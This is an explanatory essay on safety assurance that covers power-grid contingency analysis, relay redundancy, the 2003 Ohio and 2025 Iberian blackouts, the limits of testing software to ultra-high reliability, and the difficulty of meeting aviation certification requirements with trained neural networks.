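Suppose a city draws 900 megawatts (MW) through three identical parallel lines, each carrying 300 MW and with a capacity of 400 MW. If one trips, the other two must carry 450 MW each, which is 50 MW too much, and their wires will heat up, stretch and sag. The grid therefore violates the N-1 criterion even before a line fails. The operator could fix this by running a 100 MW power station inside the city. The lines would then bring in 800 MW, and if one tripped, the other two would carry exactly 400 MW each. This means a third of the lines' combined capacity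 of 1,200 MW has to stay unused.

Adding up capacities only works here because the lines are identical. Power divides according to impedance, a line's opposition to alternating current. If line C has twice the impedance of A and B, it carries half as much as either of them:

| 800 MW in total | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 320 MW | 320 MW | 160 MW |
| After losing C | 400 MW | 400 MW | – |
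| After losing A | – | 533 MW | 267 MW |

When A trips, B is overloaded by 133 MW, even though the two remaining lines have enough combined capacity (800 MW). The three lines can safely bring in only 600 MW.

A real grid has thousands of components, so operators use a computer model of its physics to run contingency analysis. This analysis has three steps and usually repeats every few minutes.

The software first estimates the present state of the grid, because meters are slightly inaccurate and some may have failed. Suppose the measured flows at a substation are 300 MW in on one line and 180 and 135 MW out on two others. These readings can't all be right, because the outflow exceeds the inflow by 15 MW. If the meters are equally accurate, the set of corrections with the smallest sum of squares changes each reading by 5 MW, giving 305 MW in and 175 and 130 MW out. A reading that needs an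 unusually large correction probably comes from a broken meter.

The software then removes one component from the model, solves the equations for the resulting flows and voltages, and compares them with the limits. It does this for each component in turn. If any single loss would break a limit, the operators change the grid's operating point, as in the example of the city power station.

After a component fails, operators have to adjust the grid so that it can withstand another failure. For example, if three identical lines, each built for 400 MW, carry 800 MW in total, losing one leaves the other two fully loaded. Losing a second would put all 800 MW on the last line. North American operators generally have about 30 minutes to restore a secure state. The N-1 criterion therefore assumes that a second component is unlikely to fail before operators have adjusted to the first loss.

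### When a relay is wrong

Relay dependability is the certainty that a relay trips when it should, and relay security is the certainty that it doesn't trip when it shouldn't. (Both words have wider meanings in computing.) A more sensitive setting catches more short circuits but also causes more false trips, so engineers have to balance dependability against security.

Redundancy can shift this balance. Suppose each relay has a 1 percent chance of missing a short circuit and a 1 percent chance of tripping in a situation where it should not. If the relays' mistakes are independent, the results are:

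| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can trip the line | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Suppose each relay independently has a 0.01 probability of missing a short circuit and a 0.01 probability of tripping the line falsely. If either of two relays can trip the line, the probability of missing a short circuit is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, but the probability of a false trip is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. Requiring both relays to agree swaps these two probabilities. If two of three relays must agree, each kind of mistake has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

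All this depends on the relays failing independently. Suppose one in ten missed trips comes from a cause that affects every relay on the line, such as an engineer copying the same wrong setting into each. Then the chance that all of them miss a short circuit is at least 0.1 percent, however many relays there are. The either-of-two arrangement would miss about 0.11 percent of short circuits, eleven times the figure in the table.

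Schweitzer and colleagues, who work for the same relay maker as Costello, estimated these effects for a complete transmission line, using fault trees like those that aviation engineers draw. Their trees include the batteries, wiring, measuring transformers, communications and breakers as well as the relays:

| Protection of one line | Failures to clear a short circuit in time, per million | False trips per million years |
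|---|---|---|
| Basic scheme | 2,562 | 23,318 |
| Duplicate scheme | 168 | 27,052 |
| Two-of-three voting | 160 | 916 |
| Duplicate scheme, with common causes | 1,178 | 28,102 |
| Two-of-three voting, with common causes | 1,170 | 1,966 |

The basic scheme would fail to clear about one short circuit in 390 quickly enough, and the duplicate scheme about one in 6,000. Adding a third set of relays hardly reduces this further, because most of the remaining failures come from breakers that receive the signal but can't interrupt the current. Voting does have a large effect on false trips, from about one in 37 years with the duplicate scheme to one in 1,100. (The basic scheme already includes a second, simpler relay at each end, which is why duplication does not double the false trips.)

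Common-cause failures undo most of the gain in dependability. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that almost all of this loss comes from mistakes in settings or design that affect every relay, and almost none from simultaneous hardware or firmware failures. Thorough testing before the equipment enters service, together with reviews of settings and designs, would cut the duplicate scheme's figure from 1,178 to 268. Sharing parts has a similar effect. If two of the three voting relays share a battery supply, a communications channel and measuring transformers, the voting scheme's figure rises from 160 to 1,464.

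These results depend on the accuracy of their inputs. The company had measured failure rates for its own relays over many years but estimated many of the other figures, including the rate of common mistakes. Its finding that two relays from one manufacturer are slightly more dependable than two from different manufacturers follows from an assumption that engineers make more mistakes when they have to set two unlike products. The company sells relays and so benefits from this conclusion, while the Texas grid operator's guide generally advises against using two identical systems.

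The evidence that relay settings matter is stronger. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an 18-month study of one utility's relays in which settings errors and other human mistakes caused 45 percent of incorrect operations, and failures of the relays themselves caused 4.5 percent. False trips outnumbered missed trips by about five to one.

The paper estimated that the relays, design work and wiring would cost about $21,000 for the basic scheme, $37,000 for the duplicate and $50,000 for voting. This assumes the batteries, measuring transformers and communications channels already exist. If they have to be added, full redundancy costs far more.

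### The 2003 blackout and the rules that followed

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that started in Ohio cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The Register (2004) reports that the official investigation found that one direct cause was a silent failure of the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The software had a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program happen to use the same data at almost the same moment.

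FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped working at about 14:14. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the failure. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed, and tripped. The operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well. A regular "still working" signal from the alarm program, with a warning if the signal stopped, would have prevented this confusion.

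Schweitzer and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a unit that sent substation data to the control room. The unit had two power supplies for redundancy, but the same voltage rise in the ground disabled both, and nothing alerted the operators that it had failed.

The alarm fault did not cause the blackout by itself. BTW Media notes that the grid was still within its limits shortly before the first of the three lines tripped at 15:05, and that the collapse became unstoppable only after about another hour of losses. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* also attributes the blackout to FirstEnergy's failure to use an effective contingency analysis, which could have shown operators after each loss what the next would do. The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area,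 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. But someone would have had to decide, based on a calculation, to cut off thousands of customers who still had power.

The investigators' main recommendation was to replace voluntary guidelines with mandatory reliability rules. A 2005 US law provided for these rules, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now writes and enforces them. NERC's *TPL-001-5.1* specifies which failures transmission grid planners must simulate.

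Part of this standard concerns single points of failure in the protection itself. Le and Kidney, in *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*, recall that such weaknesses caused three significant disturbances between 2004 and 2008. Planners must now simulate a short circuit that lasts longer than it should because a protection component without a duplicate has failed. They have to consider four kinds of component:

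- a relay with no alternative of comparable speed
- a communications system that the relays need in order to trip at normal speed
- a substation's battery supply, without which no relay there can trip a breaker
- the control circuit from that supply to the breaker's trip coil

Planners can leave out a communications system, battery supply or trip coil if a control centre monitors it and receives a report when it fails. The reasoning is the same as for hidden failures in aircraft. A battery charger does not count as a second battery.

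The standard accepts a single relay if the simulated grid stays within its limits. Otherwise, the utility needs a plan to correct the problem, and duplication is only one option. NERC phased in the standard, which took effect in July 2023, with correction plans due from July 2025 and full compliance from July 2029.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. A panel of 49 people from grid operators and regulators investigated the collapse for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the collapse the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

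In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings, partly by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines inside the country. These measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

The voltage began to climb again at 12:32, and several weaknesses combined to let it keep rising. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When about 500 MW of large plants reduced their output, they also absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further. Several conventional generators assigned to control the voltage absorbed less than they should have. Only about 58 percent of the shunt reactor capacity was in use, partly because operators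 had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. They had to reconnect each one manually and ran out of time.

At 12:32:57 relays began to trip, starting at a transformer near Granada, where high voltage on the 220 kV side disconnected 355 MW of generation. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the 400 kV grid was then at 417.9 kV, still below the usual European limit of 420. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed within about two seconds by 928 MW across several provinces. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at the plants that remained. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had tripped, leaving the peninsula's grid isolated.

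The loss of 355 MW was small, about 1.4 percent of the Spanish demand lost in the blackout. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the operators had calculated that the grid was N-1 secure that morning. But N-1 assumes that the other components keep working after the first loss, and here the rising voltage was a common cause that disconnected one plant after another.

Spain's rules also left almost no margin. They allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV and others up to 440 kV. Some owners had set their relays to trip at a lower voltage than the rules permitted, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the requirements, all failures of relay security. Disconnecting is the safe state for a plant's owner because it protects the equipment,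 but it can be dangerous for a grid that needs the plant to hold down the voltage.

The automatic defences did not help. Relays disconnected customers as designed, but engineers had planned this defence for a shortage of generation and falling frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage by reducing the load on the lines. The panel's simulations indicate that greater reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but that more inertia, the resistance of heavy rotating generators to changes in speed, would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe.

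Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed generators that tripped incorrectly or did not control voltage as required, and called the events far beyond the N-1 criterion. It has an interest in this account, and the panel agreed with only part of it. The panel also cited the manually operated reactors, which Red Eléctrica controlled, and regulations that imposed no financial penalty on conventional generators for absorbing too little reactive power. Red Eléctrica acknowledged that its daily calculations always assumed every generator would follow the rules. That assumption was false on 28 April, so a contingency analysis based on it could not have been reliable.

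The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors, a 420 kV limit in Spain, and generators that respond to voltage directly. It also recommended that grid operators check relay settings and investigate every unexpected trip, even in normal operation. These recommendations are voluntary.

One proposal, in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), extends contingency analysis to cover this kind of cascade. For each possible event, the method simulates the voltage at every overvoltage relay to check whether the relay would trip before the voltage controls could respond. In tests on four standard model grids and a larger one that reproduced the Spanish mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' time window. The researchers knew the relay settings in these simulations, but in Spain many settings differed from what the rules required, and small rooftop solar systems,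 which grid operators could not monitor, were also tripping.

### Why grid rules pay less attention to code

Grid operators recalculate every few minutes whether the grid is secure in its present state, because nobody could approve every possible state in advance. Each grid is unique, and its state changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance or the wind drops. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, builds many copies of one approved design, so careful work on a single program protects every aircraft that uses it.

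Grid safety therefore depends more on physical models, redundancy and operating margins than on certifying each line of code. TPL-001-5.1 requires planners to study what happens to the grid if a relay fails to trip, whether because of a bug or a broken wire, but not how the manufacturer wrote the relay's software. Schweitzer and colleagues wrote that few utilities, if any, independently checked manufacturers' specifications, and that many had replaced detailed wiring diagrams with electronic settings files that had little or no documentation. An aircraft manufacturer could not meet DO-178C's traceability requirements with such records.

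The grid can tolerate this because a single mistake usually does less harm. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, the basic scheme trips a line falsely about once in 43 years, or 2.7 times in a million hours. That is over two thousand times the rate aviation allows for a catastrophic failure. But on a grid that meets the N-1 criterion, the other lines take over the load and customers notice nothing.

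Stricter software rules might have removed the alarm fault in Ohio, but they would not have kept the trees trimmed. They would have done little about the main causes the panel found in Spain, where margins were too small, reactors were too slow to connect, and generators did not behave as modeled.

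## Why can testing alone not prove a failure rate of one in a billion hours?

Running a flight computer for long enough can show that it meets a modest reliability target, but showing that it fails catastrophically only once in a billion hours would take longer than recorded history. Testing alone therefore can't replace the 71 objectives of DO-178C, although it would be simpler.

### An even bet

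Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so a tester with no other information might treat every value as equally plausible at the start, which statisticians call a flat prior. After t hours without a failure, high values of λ look unlikely, because a program with a high failure rate would probably have failed by now. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives each value of λ a weight of t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving s more hours over these weights gives

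P(survive s more hours) = ∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 hours is 1 in 11, and its chance of lasting another billion hours is about one in a million.

Statisticians who prefer not to use priors get a similar answer. They find the failure rate λ at which a program would have only a 5 percent chance of running for t hours without failing. Solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the program fails less often than about once every 333 hours.

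A year has 8,760 hours, so the testing times for aviation's target are:

| Clean hours needed | What they support | One copy on test | 1,000 copies on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | An even chance of another billion | 114,000 years | 114 years |
| 3 billion | 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁹ | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test would make these times longer still.

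The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner also has many systems that could each cause a catastrophe.

### Three attempts to get round the limit

Two papers set out the problem in full in 1993. One was Littlewood and Strigini's, and the other was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli. Both papers examined whether a cleverer method than plain testing could reduce the time needed.

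Fixing each bug as testing reveals it would take too long to reach the target failure rate. Butler and Finelli estimated how long by extrapolating from an earlier experiment. After programmers had removed one bug from a program, it still failed on 98 percent of inputs, and after they had removed six, it failed on fewer than one in a thousand. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years.

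Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A tester has almost no chance of finding any particular one, but a program with a thousand of them will fail about every five years.

Separate teams can also write several versions of the program, which then vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by different people tend to fail on the same ones. Separate versions improve reliability, but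 by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

Testing also cannot show that a particular set of versions is independent enough. Suppose the two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as the multiplication predicts. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see them fail together.

A manufacturer could also cite the record of its development method. If the method has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, and the manufacturer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next program will not be reliable enough. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new program is just like the earlier ones and that the manufacturer knows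 the earlier ones really were reliable enough.

Aviation's DO-178 guidelines called for good practice and documentation because nobody could demonstrate the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software did not need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

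### What a valid test assumes

The calculations so far assume that the test is a fair sample of what the system will do in service. Bloomfield and Rushby list several conditions for a fair sample, and these are hard to meet even when the target is only one failure in a thousand demands.

Testers must draw their inputs from the operational profile, which describes the situations the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. If they test the autopilot that converts metres to feet using 3.82 instead of 3.28 only on flights that use feet, a million hours without a failure will not reveal the wrong constant.

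Testers also need a reliable way to decide whether each output is correct, which engineers call a test oracle. If the tester calculates the expected altitude with the same wrong constant as the program, the program will pass every time. The equipment that feeds inputs to the program must also reproduce real conditions accurately.

Finally, using past results to predict future failures assumes that the system and its operating conditions will remain similar. A new route, a slow build-up of data in memory or a software update can break this assumption. For example, when Airbus installed software version L104 in its elevator aileron computers, the flight hours of the previous version did not count directly as evidence about the new one.

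Faster computers have made it easier to test systems that act rarely, because many demands can be simulated in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough for a target of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it gains nothing from this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation had made much longer tests possible, but added that once a test is long enough, doubts about the oracle and the simulator become the main limit on what it can prove. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about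 it.

### What knowledge of the design adds

The even bet applies to a tester who knows nothing about the program except that it has not failed. Engineers who have checked every requirement, traced every line of code and proved that some kinds of error cannot occur know much more. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed a way to include that knowledge in the calculation. In its account, work such as meeting the objectives of DO-178C justifies a degree of confidence that the program contains no dangerous faults, in which case it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs.

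This confidence can be high but never complete, so the calculation must also allow for a faulty program. Let p be the probability that there is no fault, and suppose that a faulty program fails at rate λ. After t clean hours,

P(survive s more hours) = [p + (1 − p)·e^(−λ(t+s))] / [p + (1 − p)·e^(−λt)]

The failure rate of a faulty program, λ, is also unknown here. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves that engineers can use the single value of λ that gives the lowest answer. That answer is a guaranteed minimum for the given p, whatever the true value of λ. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference.

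Suppose engineers are 95 percent confident that a program has no dangerous fault, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The chance that it will survive another 10,000 hours depends on how often a faulty version would fail:

| If there is a fault, the program fails about once in | Chance of surviving 10,000 more hours |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | over 99.99% |
| 4,100 hours | 96.4% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99.95% |

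A fault that causes a failure every 100 hours would almost certainly have appeared during the test, while one that causes a failure every million hours will probably stay hidden through both the test and the next 10,000 hours. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about every 4,100 hours.

The 96.4 percent can be worked out from 1,000 hypothetical programs developed to this standard, of which 950 have no fault and 50 do. In the worst case, 39 of the 50 faulty programs get through the 1,000-hour test, so 989 programs pass. All 950 fault-free programs and 3 of the 39 faulty ones then survive the next 10,000 hours, which is 953 of the 989, or 96.4 percent. Without the prior confidence, the chance of surviving those hours was 9 percent.

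Most of this improvement comes from the engineers' 95 percent confidence that the program has no fault, not from the test. If they were only 50 percent confident, the same test would guarantee a 60 percent chance of surviving the next 10,000 hours. At 10 percent confidence, it would guarantee only 16 percent. The test protects against a fault that would cause a failure almost immediately. Without it, the chance of such a fault could be as high as 5 percent, which no regulator would want to accept.

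The difficult part is justifying the 95 percent. If the engineers are overconfident, the guaranteed minimum will be too high. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a mistake those objectives should have caught, and counting how many such systems had run for years without failing. Both methods have weaknesses, and Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that good evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available. In a later talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) warned that the expensive analyses behind claims of extremely rare accidents are often wrong.

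The argument also no longer holds after a single failure from a design fault, because the probability that the program has no fault is then zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic. The usual response to such a failure is to withdraw the product, find the fault and repair it, which creates a new program that needs a new argument.

### Starting with a small fleet

A tenfold gain is still far too small to get from a feasible test to a billion hours in one step. But Rushby and colleagues argue that a regulator initially needs confidence only in a new aircraft type's first few months of operation, when few aircraft are flying. Each failure-free period then provides evidence for a longer one with a larger fleet, a process they call bootstrapping.

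In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to support that much flying. If the first year also passes without a failure, the record grows to 110,000 hours, which supports 1.1 million more. Five such steps would take the total past a billion hours, although a real fleet grows much more slowly. The chance of a dangerous failure at any point in the series is at most 5 percent, because the program is 95 percent likely to have no fault.

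Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Without prior confidence, each step has only an even chance of passing without a failure, and the public is exposed to the outcome. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified confidence in the design, but says that early users still take a greater risk. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the test alone rules out only failure rates worse than about one in 3,300 hours. Passengers who board after a million failure-free hours have much better evidence of safety.

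Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at the start, but they argue that this is ethically acceptable because the risk is tolerable from the first flight and operating experience then reduces the estimate. This is a good answer if the prior confidence is sound, but if it isn't, early passengers face more risk than estimated until the mistake is discovered in operation.

### Images and road miles

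Learned systems seem even further from the target. The National Academies committee compared a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but the first is measured in wrong answers per image and the second in dangerous failures per hour. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many images the system handles per hour and how often a wrong answer causes harm.

Suppose a camera system classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At a 5 percent error rate, it would misclassify 1,800 an hour. Most of these errors might be harmless, because the system can compare several images before it acts. But successive images are very similar, so whatever caused one error may well cause another.

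The 5 percent figure is also old. In 2012, a network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier methods on ImageNet, and the best networks' error rates fell below 5 percent within a few years. Current systems do better on many tasks, but a benchmark score is weak evidence of how often a system will fail dangerously per hour on a particular aircraft or road. Even a network that misread one image in a million would make a mistake about every 28 hours in this example. Testers would also struggle to confirm such a low rate, because people usually label the images used to check the network. If they mislabel one image in a thousand, the test cannot measure an error rate of one in a million.

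Road testing counts harm directly, so it avoids the problem of units. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/t rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

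The public may not accept driverless cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year in Germany, a tenfold improvement, would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. Bloomfield and Rushby think driverless cars could plausibly have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. To demonstrate a 100-fold improvement, the same fleet would have to drive for about 1,250 years.

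A larger fleet of 2,500 cars would drive the original 275 million miles in only six months. But a company can hardly test that many cars on public roads before deployment, so it collects much of the evidence while the public is already exposed to the risk. The software and the roads also change during the driving, so it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

Researchers are trying to adapt conservative Bayesian inference to this situation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work on releasing vehicles in stages, with each stage limited to what the evidence so far supports. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much experience in one driving environment counts as evidence in another. In its example, 200 clean scenarios in the new environment raise assessors'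 confidence from 80 to 84 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old environment raises it only to 90 percent, and further old evidence adds very little. These methods make better use of driving evidence, but they still need a justified prior.

That prior is very hard to justify for a trained network. If a network misreads 3 percent of its test images, and some of those mistakes could be dangerous, its developers already know it has faults. If it makes no mistakes in the test, they still can't tell from its parameters what it would do with other images, whereas the developers of a pitch computer can read its program. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that machine learning systems can't currently be understood well enough to justify strong prior confidence.

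Suppose a pitch computer and a trained network have each run for 10,000 hours without a dangerous failure. If engineers are 95 percent confident in the pitch computer's design, they can claim at least a 96 percent chance that it will run for another 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure. If the network's developers have only its test record, they can claim only an even chance that it will run safely for another 10,000 hours.

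## Which requirements can a trained network not meet?

A small cargo aircraft without a pilot has nobody on board to watch for other traffic. Its manufacturer might fit a forward-facing camera and a network that draws a box around each aircraft it detects, and ordinary software would then decide whether to turn away. Suppose the network is required to detect any aircraft in view within 3 kilometres. This requirement is sound, and aviation engineers could check it against the system's hazards in the usual way. The difficulties start when they try to turn it into requirements for the network's internal parts.

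### Describing an aircraft in pixels

If the camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, an approaching aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 13 pixels wide at 3 kilometres, and its fuselage is about 2 pixels high. A bird with a 1-metre wingspan looks just as wide at 300 metres. The aircraft may be pale against a dark hillside or dark against a bright cloud, and its outline changes when it banks. Nobody knows how to write rules that distinguish aircraft from birds, insects and dirt on the lens in all these cases.

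Vidot and colleagues similarly argue that no text or model can define every way a runway might look in different light and weather, through sensors with their own distortions. Developers instead collect images, perhaps millions, and rely on training to supply what the written requirement leaves out.

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) locates the break between high-level and low-level requirements. DO-178C has developers refine each high-level requirement into low-level ones, which are detailed enough that a programmer needs no further information to write the code. The detector has a high-level requirement, but engineers can't refine it this far. If they could, they could program the detector by hand, and they turn to networks for tasks where this has failed. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest replacing the missing requirements with the training data, the architecture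 (how the network's layers are arranged) and the learning configuration, which includes the loss function, the random seeds and the software versions. These are enough to reproduce the network, but someone who studies all three still can't tell whether it will detect a white glider in front of a cloud.

The data set therefore has to act as the specification, and developers need a way to judge whether it is complete. Aravantinos and Diehl propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the operating conditions into parts and links each image to the part it represents. For the detector, developers might distinguish five distances, six backgrounds, five kinds of light, four types of aircraft and eight viewing directions. Counting the images for each of the 4,800 combinations would show which have none.

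Such a count is useful, but it only includes factors that somebody thought of. If nobody listed raindrops on the lens, all 4,800 combinations could have images even if none of those images showed raindrops. Measuring coverage directly in the pixels doesn't work well either. The National Academies committee points out that with so many pixels, every image is far from every other, so it is hard to define what covering the possibilities would mean. Many projects also use images collected for another purpose. Durand and colleagues describe an FAA proposal for a numerical indicator of whether training data cover a model's operating range, but so far it applies only to a single neuron without an activation function, which is about as simple as the formula for a straight line.

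The test set has a related weakness. Aravantinos and Diehl note that nobody can expect a network to pass every test. If a pitch computer fails one requirement-based test in a hundred, the programmer has a bug to fix, but the detector's developers may consider missing one aircraft in a hundred a good result. They have no low-level requirement for judging whether that miss was acceptable.

### A trail that ends at the data

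In ordinary software, a trace may be just a requirement number in a comment above a function. Aravantinos and Diehl explain that it is valuable because it makes engineers look for a justification.

Suppose the detector has 25 million weights. An engineer can't match any of them to a specific requirement. Durand and colleagues explain that different parts of such a network become active for different images, so nobody can trace the effect of a single weight on the output. The network's intermediate results between pixels and boxes don't correspond to anything in the requirements either.

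Developers can trace the data instead. Durand and colleagues recommend storing every image and label under version control and recording each correction. They also recommend recording the random seeds and hardware used in training, so that developers can reproduce earlier versions of the network. Zietsman reports that ED-324, an aviation standard for machine learning still in preparation, also moves from tracing code to tracing where data and models came from.

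These records help after a failure. If the detector misses a white glider, its developers can look up how many white gliders were in the training data. Suppose they find only 12, add 5,000 more, and retrain, and the new network detects the glider. But retraining may have adjusted all 25 million weights, and the developers can't tell from the records whether the network has become worse at detecting something else. By contrast, an engineer who changes one line of the pitch computer's program can follow the links to the requirements the change affects and repeat the relevant tests.

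A project's history matters more for a network than for ordinary code. Programmers also work by trial and error, but the finished program usually makes sense without a record of their mistakes. According to Aravantinos and Diehl, the sequence of changes developers made is often the only way to understand why a network ended up as it did. This history explains why the developers chose this network over the previous one, but not why it puts a box around a particular smudge.

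### Covering the code and covering the neurons

The program that runs a simple network is very short. For each layer, it computes

x = max(0, W·x + b)

where x starts as the pixel values and W and b hold that layer's weights. A single image runs every line. The only decision is whether each result is above zero, and among thousands of results in one image, some will be and some won't. That decision has just one condition, so even modified condition/decision coverage, the level A measure, is complete after one image. The coverage report would look the same for a well-trained detector and for one with random weights.

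Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage of the neurons, the units that each compute one of these results. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. It compared neuron coverage with ordinary line coverage on ten randomly chosen inputs and concluded that neuron coverage measured test thoroughness much better. The full test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits. On a malware data set, coverage reached 100 percent.

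*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites later experiments in which 25 random inputs were enough for nearly 100 percent neuron coverage. It adds that testers could still find misbehaviour in unusual cases after reaching 100 percent. These results probably differ from those for the digit networks because the networks and thresholds were different. Whatever the reason, a percentage that depends so strongly on the tester's choices is hard to use as a standard.

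Other measures are more detailed. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another checks whether the tests produce outputs outside the range that occurred in training. Surprise coverage compares the network's internal activity on a test image with its activity on the training images. A version of modified condition/decision coverage treats neurons in one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates this version alongside the simpler measures.

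Neural Coverage (NLC), a criterion from 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this measure can fall when tests are added. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, which reduces the measured coverage.

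NLC handles this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tester runs +5 and −5 first, the score rises to 25, then to 62.5 after the other two tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other tests don't count. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the result by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

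Even a well-behaved coverage measure must relate to something that matters for safety, and the evidence that these measures do is weak. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes results suggesting that the earlier criteria do not easily combine strong error detection with sensitivity to test diversity. According to *ADEPT* (2026), which offers a common software framework for these measures, practitioners also have difficulty selecting and applying them.

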